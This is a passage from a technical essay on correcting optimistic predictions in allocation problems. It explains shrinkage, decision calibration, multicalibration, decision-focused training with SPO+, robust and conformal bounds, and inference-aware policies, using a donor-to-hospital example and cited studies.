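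A wrong prior can even create a false gain where the data contain none. Ridge regression is equivalent to taking posterior means under a prior in which the coefficients are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variance. In Bastani and colleagues' ridge example, this prior makes coefficients of 5 and 5 far more probable than the true 10 and 0, which leads to the false gain. The allocation depends on the predicted difference between options, and shrinking the coefficients does not necessarily shrink that difference.

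### Tests of shrinkage

Mudd and colleagues simulated experiments and kept only those whose estimated effect was statistically significant. When the prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage with one τ for all experiments gave unbiased estimates for the selected experiments, while the raw estimates were too high. When a few true effects were very large, a normal prior fit poorly and ordinary shrinkage became less accurate than the raw estimates, because it lowered the estimates for real successes as well as those that were high by chance.

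Their hybrid method lets the strength of shrinkage vary with the estimate itself. It assumes a prior mean of zero and replaces τ² in the formula for α by (estimate² + τ²)/4. If τ and the standard error are both 1, the two methods compare as follows:

| Raw estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

Ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate. The hybrid method shrinks small estimates more and barely changes very large ones, because an effect ten standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

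The researchers then used 167 real experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples. They compared each method's estimate from the first experiment with the result of the second. The average absolute error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid (21% lower). Noise in the repeat experiments accounts for part of the remaining error, so the true improvements are probably larger in relative terms. But the published averages have no standard errors, so it is hard to judge the difference between the two kinds of shrinkage.

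It is unclear how far this carries over to allocation. The hybrid method uses each estimate to set its own prior, so its output is not a true posterior mean and the guarantee of no optimism doesn't strictly apply. This matters most when many options are nearly equal. The highest estimate among 100 equally good options is about 2.5 standard errors too high, and the hybrid formula would lower an estimate of that size only to about 1.5. Ordinary shrinkage with a well-estimated τ close to zero would remove nearly all of the excess. Choosing among 100 similar hospitals for each donor is closer to this case than to a company's search for a rare breakthrough.

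Mudd and colleagues also simulated selection that depends on information left out of the analysis. For example, a team might launch a change only if both clicks and revenue rise, then estimate the effect on revenue alone. The more closely the two effects were correlated, the more ordinary shrinkage overcorrected. The hybrid method had less bias but a larger mean squared error. An allocation faces the same problem if staff override the algorithm using knowledge that the model lacks.

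Berman and colleagues tested ordinary shrinkage in simulations fitted to data from Optimizely, a platform for online experiments. They assumed that 82% of the treatments had no effect and split 5,700 visitors equally among two to ten treatments. Shrinkage gave the lowest mean squared error when there were few treatments, but corrections based on resampling did better as the number grew. Picking the treatment with the highest raw estimate still gave the lowest regret, as it had in their simpler simulations with equal samples.

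### Calibration on the chosen pairs

Shrinkage relies on a description of how the true weights vary. Calibration compares predictions with recorded responses instead, and needs no prior, but the usual checks look at the wrong pairs. Suppose half of a system's donors are younger and half are older, and neither of two hospitals has a capacity limit:

| | Hospital 1: predicted | Hospital 1: true | Hospital 2: predicted | Hospital 2: true |
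|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger donors | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Older donors | 4% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Each hospital's predictions are perfectly calibrated. At hospital 1, the model predicts 4% for everybody and 4% respond. At hospital 2, its predictions are correct for both younger and older donors. But if the planner sends each donor to the hospital with the higher prediction, younger donors go to hospital 1 and older donors go to hospital 2. The forecast response rate is then 4.5%, but the true rate is 3.5%. Sending everybody to either hospital would have achieved 4.0%. The best allocation is the opposite of the chosen one and achieves 4.5%.

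The mistake arises because the choice of hospital depends on both predictions, and the prediction for hospital 2 contains information about age that the model for hospital 1 misses. Checking calibration separately for each hospital cannot reveal this. Comparing predictions with responses among only the donors sent to hospital 1 does, since the predicted response rate is 4% and the actual rate is 2%.

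*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines decision calibration for a decision-maker who chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to the predictions. The predictions are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if, for every loss in the set and every decision rule that would be optimal for some loss in the set, the average loss computed from the predictions equals the average loss actually incurred. A decision-maker whose loss function is in the set can therefore predict the average loss from the chosen actions without underestimating it. They also could not reduce that loss by acting on the same predictions as if they had a different loss function from the set.

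Full calibration of a prediction with many components requires enough data for every combination of predicted values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Decision calibration groups all predictions that lead to the same action, so a decision rule with K actions has only K groups. In each group, the average prediction must match the average outcome. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and possible outcomes, even if the predictions have to serve every loss function with K actions.

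Zhao and colleagues' correction finds the division into K groups where predictions and outcomes differ most, shifts the predictions in each group by that group's average error, and repeats until no division shows a large error. For a tolerance of ε, the number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε². Finding the worst division is the hard part, so they search with a smooth approximation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. A planner with one known objective can skip the search, because each group is the set of people for whom a particular option looks best.

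In a test on photographs of skin lesions, a neural network predicted which of seven conditions each photograph showed, and a hypothetical hospital decided whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss. Afterwards the two almost matched. For 500 random loss functions with three actions each, about five rounds of correction were enough to reduce the gap between predicted and true loss, but the decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, the correction still helped with 1,000 categories, though less, and it was more prone to overfitting. Both tests suggest that the correction improves the predicted losses more than the decisions.

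In the donor example it would do both. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter variant, which requires the predictions for every option to be right on average within each group, including the options that the group does not receive. One round of correction then lowers hospital 1's prediction for younger donors from 4% to 2% and raises it for older donors from 4% to 6%, and the planner finds the best allocation. To correct the prediction for older donors, the planner needs to know how they respond to hospital 1, although the current policy would never send them there.

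Zhao and colleagues stress that these guarantees hold only on average over a population. A hospital can rely on its predicted total losses, but it cannot promise an individual patient that the prediction is right for them.

### Multicalibration for matchings

Decision calibration is hard to apply when the action is a whole matching, because there are too many possible matchings to check each one. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues instead check only a limited list of totals. They start from a set of candidate rules, each of which turns the original predictions into a matching. One rule might maximise the predicted total, while another might first halve the predictions for a hospital whose results are known to fall short of them. They aim to correct the predictions so that the ordinary optimiser, using the corrected predictions, does at least as well as the best candidate rule did using the original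 ones.

The first section gave a simplified version of the motivating example. In the general version, option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 1/ε, for some small ε. The predictor outputs 1/ε² for option 2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Choosing the option with the higher prediction therefore picks the wrong one with probability 1 − ε and earns 2 − ε on average instead of 1/ε, so the loss grows without limit as ε shrinks.

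The error appears in the optimiser's own choices. With an ε of one tenth, their predicted value averages 10.9, but their true value averages only 1.9. An average check on option 2 does not detect this error, just as it detected nothing about hospital 1.

Multicalibration is calibration within each of many specified subsets of cases. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues use a form that requires the predicted and true totals to agree, on average, over certain sets of edges:

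- for each candidate rule, the edges that the rule selects when given the original predictions;
- the edges that the optimiser selects when given the corrected predictions.

The proof needs three steps. Write M for the matching that some candidate rule selects from the original predictions, and M* for the one that the optimiser selects from the corrected predictions. Let V be true value and V̂ value according to the corrected predictions, both averaged over cases. If every required total is accurate to within ε/2, then

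V(M) ≤ V̂(M) + ε/2 ≤ V̂(M*) + ε/2 ≤ V(M*) + ε.

The first step holds because the candidate's total is accurate, the second because the optimiser maximises V̂, and the third because the optimiser's total is accurate. The worst-case bound on regret had the same structure but required every edge to be accurate, whereas here individual edges can be wrong as long as these totals are right.

The correction algorithm checks the predicted total for each set of edges against a sample of data. If the total for a set is too high or too low, the algorithm lowers or raises the prediction for every edge in that set by a small fixed amount, keeps the predictions between 0 and 1, and checks again. Each step reduces the mean squared error of the predictions, so the process must eventually stop.

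The donor example illustrates this with three candidate rules: send everyone to hospital 1, send everyone to hospital 2, or send each donor to the hospital with the higher prediction. For brevity, each step below removes the whole error at once.

| Step | Set of edges with an error | Predicted | True | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher original prediction | 4.5% | 3.5% | −1.0 |
| 2 | Everybody to hospital 1 | 3.5% | 4.0% | +0.5 |
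| 3 | Everybody to hospital 2 | 3.5% | 4.0% | +0.5 |
| 4 | Higher original prediction | 4.0% | 3.5% | −0.5 |
| 5 | Higher corrected prediction | 4.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 |

For younger donors, the final predictions are 3% at hospital 1 and 4% at hospital 2. For older donors, they are 5% at hospital 1 and 4% at hospital 2. Each prediction is off by one percentage point, but every checked total is right. The optimiser now sends younger donors to hospital 2 and older donors to hospital 1, and its forecast of 4.5% is correct. The theorem guaranteed only 4.0%, the rate achieved by the best candidate rule.

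### What the guarantee costs

If every check uses fresh data, the number of samples needed grows roughly as n⁵/ε⁴, where n is the number of people and options combined. A more elaborate method that reuses data safely reduces this to n³·⁵/ε³. In both cases the number of candidate rules matters little, because the number of samples needed depends only on its logarithm.

A planner could also estimate how well each candidate rule performs and adopt the best. That takes about n²/ε² samples, so doubling n requires four times as many, compared with 32 times as many for the basic multicalibration method. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that their approach improves the predictions themselves and lets the system keep one standard optimiser. Developers who notice bad allocations often add special rules that override the optimiser in certain situations, and these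 rules accumulate and go out of date. With multicalibration, developers can instead add the rule to the list of candidates, and the correction will incorporate whatever is useful in it.

The bounds are also for the worst-case original predictor. The number of steps is proportional to the predictor's initial mean squared error, so an accurate predictor needs fewer steps.

The researchers' experiments used synthetic data and graphs of ten nodes in which any two could be paired, giving 45 edges. Each case had ten features. The true weights depended on the features and their squares, but the original model was linear apart from a final transformation that kept its predictions between 0 and 1, so it would have made systematic errors even with unlimited data. The candidate rules multiplied the predictions for each edge by factors between 0 and 1 before optimising, using 1,024 randomly drawn sets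 of factors.

Once the algorithm had enough data to converge, optimising over the corrected predictions beat the best candidate rule, on average across five random versions of the problem. Convergence took about 262,000 samples with ε at 1/4 and about a million with ε at 1/8. In theory, it would have required hundreds to thousands of times more. With a strict tolerance and small samples, the algorithm often failed to converge.

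These results show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but conditions in a real response system are much less favourable. Every synthetic sample included the outcome on all 45 edges, whereas a matching of ten nodes would reveal at most five. The planner would have to fill in the rest with inverse probability weighting (IPW), which adds noise. The synthetic outcomes were also continuous and had little randomness, whereas real responses are yes-or-no and rare. If 4% of people respond, it takes 9,600 notifications to measure the response rate on one set of pairs with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

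The original model was trained on only about 10,000 samples, and the correction used at least 26 times as many. A more flexible model trained on all of these samples might have captured the squared features directly and left little to correct. Multicalibration is more attractive when the planner cannot retrain the model, or when nobody knows which feature it lacks.

### Acting cautiously on partly calibrated predictions

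Kiyani and colleagues study what a planner should do when the predictions have passed some calibration checks but cannot be corrected further. They use a minimax approach, choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across all sets of true weights compatible with those checks.

If the planner knows only that each hospital's average prediction is right, the cautious policy sends everybody to the hospital with the higher average. In the donor example both averages are 4%, so either choice yields 4.0%, better than the 3.5% from trusting the individual predictions. If the planner has checked calibration within several ranges of prediction, the cautious policy acts on the average for each range rather than on individual predictions.

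Kiyani and colleagues prove that the policy becomes the ordinary plug-in policy as soon as the predictions are decision calibrated in the stricter sense described above. Passing further checks does not change it.

They tested a cautious policy on two public datasets, using a form of calibration that models trained to minimise squared error have approximately for free. The decisions were how many bicycles to provide for a day's hire and how much to invest in housing. The table gives average utility on ordinary test data and on data altered to be as bad as possible for the plug-in policy without violating the calibration:

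| Dataset and conditions | Plug-in policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire, ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycle hire, altered | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, altered | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious approach did 2% to 4% worse under ordinary conditions and 5% to 7% better under the altered ones. It is worthwhile only if the altered conditions are likely enough, and an adversary designed to defeat one particular policy is a severe test.

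The minimax and multicalibration results give different guarantees. A model that predicts 4% for everybody at both hospitals is decision calibrated, so trusting it is the best policy in the worst case, but all the information about age in the original predictions is lost. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues instead compare their result with what the best candidate rule could have achieved with the original predictions. This guarantee is more useful for a planner with plenty of suitable data, while the minimax policy is a fallback for planners who must use a model as it is.

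### Errors that neither correction removes

Both corrections can use only the data the system has recorded. If the donor example had no data on age or anything related to it, the best possible predictions would be 4% everywhere, and no allocation based on them could be expected to exceed 4.0%, half a percentage point below what is achievable when age is recorded.

Confounded data are more dangerous because they produce wrong estimates that look precise. The earlier hospital had an estimated rate of 7%, but its past notifications had gone mainly to unusually willing donors. With a prior equivalent to 4 responses in 100 notifications, shrinkage would lower the estimate only to about 6.98%, because it depends on the amount of data, not how they were collected. Recalibrating on the same records would make the 7% look correct. The planner needs records from randomised notifications, or at least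 enough information about past donors to adjust for their greater willingness.

Both methods fail when conditions change. Recalibrating the Swiss placement models on records from before 2020 would not have corrected their predictions for the pandemic, and a prior estimated from the same years would have been equally out of date. Even the cautious policy protects only against changes that leave the checked averages intact, and a collapse in hiring would change those averages.

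## Changing the training objective or the optimiser

Shrinkage and calibration correct the predictions after training but leave the optimiser unchanged. A planner can instead train the model specifically for the allocation task, have the optimiser account for uncertainty in the weights, or look for a policy whose gain a later test is likely to confirm.

### Training on regret

Ordinary training minimises a prediction error, such as log loss, that gives no extra weight to the edges the allocation depends on. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to minimise regret. For each past case, regret is how much worse the allocation based on the model's predictions performs than the best allocation for the recorded outcomes.

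Training on regret is difficult because most models learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes in whichever direction reduces the loss, and small changes in a prediction usually leave regret the same. In the two-donor example, suppose only the prediction for donor A at hospital 1 can vary. Regret is zero if the prediction is below 8% and two percentage points if it is above. At 9%, a small change in the prediction leaves the regret at two points, so the gradient is zero. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) describes regret as flat almost everywhere, with sharp jumps.

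Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a substitute called SPO+. For weights that the planner wants to maximise, it is

SPO+ = maxₓ Σ (2ŵᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ − Σ (2ŵᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ) x*ᵢⱼ,

where w is the recorded outcome in a past case and x* is the best allocation for those outcomes. Since 2ŵ − w equals w + 2(ŵ − w), these are the true weights with twice the model's error added. SPO+ measures how far x* falls short of the best allocation under these distorted weights. It is zero only if x* would still be optimal with errors twice as large.

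| Prediction for A at hospital 1 | Predicted lead of the better matching | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (correct) | 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| 7% | 1 point | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 points | 0 | 1 |
| 8.5% | −0.5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 9% | −1 point | 2 | 4 |

SPO+ falls steadily as the prediction drops from 9% to 7%, so gradient descent can follow it. Elmachtoub and Grigas derive it from regret in three steps:

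1. They rewrite regret as maxₓ Σ(αŵ − w)x, minus α times the highest predicted total, plus the true value of x*. This is exact if α is large enough, and an upper bound otherwise.
2. They set α to 2.
3. They replace the highest predicted total with the predicted total of x*, which cannot be higher.

Each step can only increase the loss, so SPO+ is never below regret. SPO+ is also convex in the predictions, so for a linear model any local minimum is also a global one. Regret is not convex, which is why *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses SPO+.

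Each training step solves the allocation problem with weights 2ŵ − w. It then lowers the predictions on the edges in that solution and raises those on the edges in x*. With the mistaken 9%, the solution pairs A with hospital 1 and B with hospital 2. The step lowers the predictions for those two pairs and raises the other two, even though three of the four were already correct.

### A less accurate model that allocates better

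Suppose donors can go to either of two hospitals, neither of which has a capacity limit. Everyone responds to hospital 2 with probability 4%, and the planner knows this. At hospital 1, the response rate depends on how many actions a donor has recently taken, and the planner's model has to be a straight line. The three groups of donors are equally large:

| Recent actions | True rate at hospital 1 | Least-squares line | A line with zero SPO+ |
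|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 7% |

The least-squares line has a typical error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the other line, but allocating donors with it wrongly sends the middle group to hospital 1. With 1,000 donors in each group, that allocation produces 170 responses. Allocating with the less accurate line produces 180, the most possible.

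The less accurate line also gives a worse forecast, of 150 responses. Decision-focused training doesn't push predictions towards calibrated probabilities, since doubling every prediction leaves the allocation and its regret unchanged. The planner therefore needs a separate estimate of the allocation's value. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with 20 observations of two routes, in which the lines that always lead to the cheaper route are far from the data. They suggest combining the two losses to keep the predictions closer to the data.

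A model with a separate rate for each group would have made both the allocation and the forecast correct. The least-squares line fails because a straight line cannot represent the true rates, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

### When it beats ordinary training

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested linear models on finding the lowest-cost path across a five-by-five grid. The true cost of each edge was a polynomial function of five features, and a higher degree made the linear models more misspecified. At degrees 1 and 2 the methods performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. At higher degrees SPO+ was generally best. With 5,000 training cases, however, ordinary random forests performed about as well as the linear SPO+ model. SPO+ can therefore lose much of its advantage if the planner has enough data to train a flexible model.

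If the model has the correct form, ordinary training can learn faster than training on regret. In Hu and colleagues' example of estimating a cut-off, regret is the same for every cut-off between two neighbouring observations, so training on regret cannot determine which is best. Least squares also uses the size of each outcome, so without noise it finds the cut-off exactly, while training on regret still leaves an error.

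*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for smooth, nonlinear problems such as choosing stock levels. When the model is correct and data is plentiful, ordinary estimation is less likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of regret, because maximum likelihood uses the data most efficiently. When the model is misspecified, the order is reversed.

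No model is exactly right, so the degree of misspecification matters. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) find that integrated training is less prone to large regret when the model is sufficiently wrong, but that ordinary estimation can do better when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and shows that some kinds of misspecification have little impact on decisions. An error shared by all of a donor's edges is similarly harmless when the allocation serves everybody.

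These smooth problems do not include matchings, but Hu and colleagues' results for linear objectives also suggest that a planner with a crude model has more to gain from decision-focused training than one with well-fitted boosted trees.

### Rare responses and missing outcomes

A further problem with SPO+ is that individual responses don't satisfy the assumptions behind its guarantees. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ leads to the right decisions if outcomes have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, add that a model fitted by minimising SPO+ on finite data has low excess regret with high probability. Yes-or-no responses are not continuous, and when they are rare, their distribution is far from symmetric.

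Suppose a donor has a 6% chance of responding to hospital 1 and, independently, a 4% chance of responding to hospital 2. In about 90% of cases the donor would respond to neither, so the recorded outcomes are tied. If the training procedure breaks these ties at random, the average SPO+ loss is 0.112 for the correct predictions and 0.095 for predictions that make the hospitals equal. Minimising SPO+ would therefore hide the difference between the hospitals. Log loss does not have this problem. A planner could instead train with SPO+ on response rates for groups of donors, but would have to estimate those rates first.

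A notification system would also record only one of each donor's two outcomes. If another response model estimated the missing outcomes, its errors would carry over into the decision-focused model.

### Maternal health calls in India

Some field evidence comes from a programme in India that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers have time to call only some of them. The system predicts how each woman's engagement would change with and without a call, then ranks the women by an index similar to the one used for food rescue volunteers.

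*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) reports a six-week field study with 9,000 women. Calls chosen by a decision-focused model significantly reduced the decline in engagement, but calls chosen by a conventionally trained model did not.

This is encouraging, since most other evidence comes from simulations. However, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the two effects differ. The study also measured only listening to messages, so it does not show that the women's health improved.

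### Using prices to reduce the cost of training

SPO+ requires solving an allocation problem for every training case on every pass through the data. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues reduce this computation with prices like those in Kuhn's budget, which allotted one percentage point to hospital 1's only place. Suitable prices split the allocation problem into separate choices, in which each donor picks the hospital with the highest weight minus price. Any price between 1 and 3 points at hospital 1 then sends A to hospital 2 and B to hospital 1.

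The dual-guided loss replaces each of these choices with probabilities that change smoothly with the predictions. An option's probability is proportional to exp((ŵᵢⱼ − λⱼ)/τ), where λⱼ is the price and τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best option. Suppose the price is 2 points, τ is 1 point and the model predicts 9% for A at hospital 1. A's scores (prediction minus price) are then 7 for hospital 1 and 5 for the other option, so A goes to hospital 1 with probability 88%. If the prediction falls to 8%, the probability falls to 73%, so the loss reflects the improvement.

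The practical version also subtracts the prices from the true weights. Otherwise, training would reward sending A to hospital 1, where A's true weight is higher, without counting what B would lose. The researchers found that without this step, training tended to inflate the predictions for valuable options when places were scarce. They add a squared-error term to keep the predictions realistic.

The prices need only occasional updates. With 400 training cases, updating them every 20 passes means solving an average of 20 allocation problems per pass, compared with 400 for SPO+.

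The researchers tested the method on selecting electricity time slots and on a synthetic version of refugee placement, with 10 or 50 people and three locations. Their method reached low regret much sooner than SPO+. Another method, which differentiates through a smoothed optimisation problem, ended with slightly lower regret on the larger problems but took roughly 100 times as much computing time.

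The placement data favoured decision-focused learning because the true outcomes included interactions that the logistic regression could not represent. The data also included every person's outcome at every location. The results show that this kind of training can be fast, but not that it would improve real placements.

### Optimising against low values

A cautious planner can keep the ordinary response model but replace each weight with a lower bound:

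maximise Σ (ŵᵢⱼ − z sᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the standard error of the estimate and z sets the degree of caution. If errors are normal, a z of 1.64 gives a bound that each true weight exceeds with probability 95%. This is still an assignment problem, so the Hungarian method can solve it.

Robust optimisation generalises the idea. The planner specifies a set U of plausible weights and solves

maxₓ min over w in U of Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ.

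If U allows every weight to be at its lower bound at the same time, this is the same as using lower bounds. That is very pessimistic when errors are independent, because they seldom all go in the same direction. A common alternative limits the total size of the errors, by requiring Σ((wᵢⱼ − ŵᵢⱼ)/sᵢⱼ)² ≤ κ². The worst-case value of an allocation is then

Σ ŵᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ − κ √(Σ sᵢⱼ² xᵢⱼ),

if we ignore the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The penalty grows with the square root of the number of pairs. The objective is no longer a sum over edges, though, so the planner needs a more general solver. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same principle to a set of plausible probability distributions. As Elmachtoub and colleagues note in their 2023 paper, it is sometimes approximately equivalent to regularisation.

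If every true weight is within z sᵢⱼ of its estimate, the pessimistic allocation's regret is at most 2z times the sum of the standard errors over the best allocation's edges. This is because the pessimistic allocation is worth at least its lower-bound total, which is at least the best allocation's lower-bound total. The best allocation's lower-bound total is in turn below its true value by no more than the regret bound. Very uncertain edges outside the best allocation do not weaken this bound, but the plug-in allocation might choose them by mistake.

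### How much caution

In an earlier example, 1,000 donors each had ten equally good hospitals, and prediction errors of one percentage point led to a forecast of 55 responses when the true value was 40. These are the cautious forecasts for different choices of U:

| Set of plausible weights | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Estimates taken at face value | 55 |
| Total error limited, with κ = 1.64 | 55 |
| Each edge at its 95% lower bound | 39 |
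| Total error limited, with 95% confidence for all 10,000 weights together | 23 |
| Each edge at a lower bound, with 95% confidence for all 10,000 together | 11 |

A κ of 1.64 gives a valid 95% lower bound for an allocation fixed in advance, but here it lowers the forecast by only half a response because it does not account for selection. The sets that cover all the weights together are safe but give forecasts far below the true value. Separate 95% bounds come close to the true value only by coincidence, because the highest of ten errors averages 1.54 standard errors. With 100 hospitals per donor, that average is 2.5 standard errors, and the forecast would again be too high.

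All five choices lead to the same allocation. If every edge is equally uncertain and every allocation has the same number of pairs, penalising uncertainty lowers every total by the same amount. The penalty changes the allocation only when some edges are more uncertain than others.

Whether this helps depends on which edges have little data. Suppose one of ten hospitals has a true response rate of 5.5% and the other nine have 4%:

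| Data on each hospital | Best hospital chosen by raw rate | Best hospital chosen by 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 notifications for the best, 100 for each other | 12% of the time | 96% of the time |
| 100 notifications for the best, 10,000 for each other | 65% of the time | 10% of the time |

Weighting by a lower bound keeps a good hospital with a long record from losing to lucky competitors, but it nearly always rules out a good hospital with a short record. For instance, a hospital with 8 responses in 100 has a lower bound of 3.5% and ranks below one with 450 in 10,000, whose bound is 4.2%. Shrinkage with a prior equivalent to 4 responses in 100 would put the first hospital's estimated rate at 6.0% and rank it higher. This estimate, the posterior mean, is the better weight for a planner who wants to maximise expected responses and trusts the prior. A lower bound makes sense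 if a bad result would be especially harmful.

The excluded hospital would need only about 35 more notifications at the same response rate to be selected, but it will not receive them under a cautious policy. Replacing the penalty for uncertainty with a bonus would direct notifications to such hospitals, but would reduce immediate responses somewhat.

Planners can also choose z by running the allocation with several values and comparing the results on held-out records, provided that they keep a further set for the final evaluation. Under the conditions described earlier, Gupta and colleagues' correction allows this comparison without held-out data. It applies to weights that are a linear function of each estimate plus a constant, which includes ŵ − zs when s is known. Their error bounds hold for all policies in such a class at once, so planners can compare many values of z.

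### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction sets bounds from past errors without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Suppose a planner has predicted response rates for 99 hospitals and later measures the actual rates accurately. The planner ranks the 99 overestimates from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 2.5 points. If a new hospital comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the prediction minus 2.5 points is a valid lower bound on its response rate with probability at least 90%.

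Subtracting 2.5 points from every hospital's weight would not change which hospital has the highest weight. The margin can change the choice only if it varies between hospitals. One way to vary it is to divide each past error by its standard error before ranking the errors, then multiply the result by the new hospital's standard error.

The method also needs to be applied to rates, because conformal prediction on individual responses bounds whether a person responds, not the probability that they will. If only 4% of people respond, the 90% lower bound is typically zero for nearly everybody, which is correct but useless for allocation.

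Selection also weakens the guarantee. If ten hospitals are equally good, have equally uncertain estimates and each have a separate 90% bound, the planner will choose the one with the largest overestimate. With independent errors, that hospital's bound fails whenever any of the ten fails, which happens 65% of the time. Raising each bound to 99% reduces this to about 10%. With 99 past hospitals, however, a 99% bound uses the largest overestimate among them, so one unusual hospital could determine the margin for all the others.

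### Choosing a gain that a test can confirm

A policy may be a real improvement and still fail a later evaluation because the estimate of its gain is too noisy. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore consider both a policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, the estimated gain divided by its standard error. The planner evaluates the final policy with IPW on separate test data.

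The simplest case is whether to make an offer. Let dᵢ be the uplift for person i, and aᵢ the change in that person's chance of an offer between the old policy and the new one. Let vᵢ be the variance of the IPW estimate of dᵢ. For N people,

expected gain = (1/N) Σ dᵢaᵢ

standard error = (1/N) √(Σ vᵢaᵢ²).

The best policies have aᵢ = k dᵢ/vᵢ, except that a person's chance of an offer stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1. The planner chooses k, and a larger k raises the expected gain until everyone's chance has reached one of these limits. The expected z-score stays constant until the first person reaches a limit, then falls. People whose chance of an offer does not change add nothing to the estimated gain or its noise, so the policy makes large changes only where the uplift is large relative to the noise.

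In the earlier uplift example, notifications raised one group's response probability from 1% to 5% and the other's from 9% to 10%. Suppose there are now 500 people in each group, half of whom received a notification at random under the old policy. The test requires a z-score above 1.96:

| Notified in the 5% group | Notified in the 10% group | Expected extra responses | Expected z-score | Chance of passing |
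|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 10.2 | 2.6 | 75% |
| 100% | 75% | 11.3 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 12.5 | 1.6 | 35% |

Notifying everybody produces the most responses but would probably fail the test. The first policy gives up 18% of the expected gain and more than doubles the chance of passing. It does this by leaving the 10% group close to the old coin toss, because notifying that group adds little benefit and a lot of noise.

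All the policies that achieve this trade-off involve some randomness, except the one with the highest expected gain. Methods that penalise a policy's variance also achieve the trade-off if the planner knows the true means and variances. In practice, the planner estimates both from training data, so overestimates can still affect the choice of policy.

### Results for vaccination messages and refugees

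Bastani and colleagues applied the method to a randomised study of 22 text messages that encouraged about 680,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccination. They trained random forests on 474,667 patients and evaluated the policies on another 203,429. When they chose the message that appeared best for each patient, the model predicted a 20% increase in the vaccination rate. The IPW estimate of the increase was 3.5% and was not statistically significant.

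An inference-aware policy also had an estimated gain of about 3.5%, but this gain was significant at the 95% level. The policy gave about half the patients a fixed message and chose messages at random for the others. A more cautious policy randomised for everybody and had half the estimated gain, significant at the 99% level. The model's predictions were far too high for the inference-aware policies as well.

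The researchers appear to have chosen these two policies by their results on the test data. A planner who did the same would again be selecting partly on noise, and the stated significance would be too favourable. The paper recommends choosing one policy in advance and gives a formula for k based on the desired gain and minimum z-score.

They also simulated refugee placement, with each location able to take a quarter more refugees than before. Capacities rule out the simple formula for aᵢ, so they solved the problem numerically, requiring only that the expected number of refugees at each location stay within its capacity. The random forests predicted large gains in all three versions of the simulation:

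| Differences in where refugees do best | Policy with the highest predicted gain | Inference-aware policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Small | No significant gain | Significant at up to the 99% level |
| Medium | Barely significant at the 95% level | Significant at the 99% level |

Where a gain was possible, the inference-aware policies achieved about as much as the policy with the highest predicted gain. This suggests that a planner can be more certain of a gain without giving up much of it when the extra gain predicted for the top policy is mostly prediction error. However, the simulated outcomes followed a simple logistic formula and the past placements were random, so real placements would be a harder test.

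A small benefit can still have a high z-score. The method favours people whose gains are easy to measure, and may neglect others whose gains are large but variable. It is most useful when a planner must demonstrate an improvement before adopting a policy. If the planner only has to choose which policy to run next, it may not be worth giving up expected responses for a clearer test result.

### Requirements and costs

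| Approach | What the planner needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused learning | Outcomes or good estimates for every edge in past cases, and the constraints of the allocation | More computing, and predictions that may not be usable as probabilities |
| Lower bounds and robust optimisation | Reliable standard errors or comparable past errors, and a chosen level of caution | Good options with short records may never be chosen |
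| Inference-aware policy optimisation | Known past assignment probabilities, estimates of means and variances, and separate test data | A smaller expected gain and partly random assignments |

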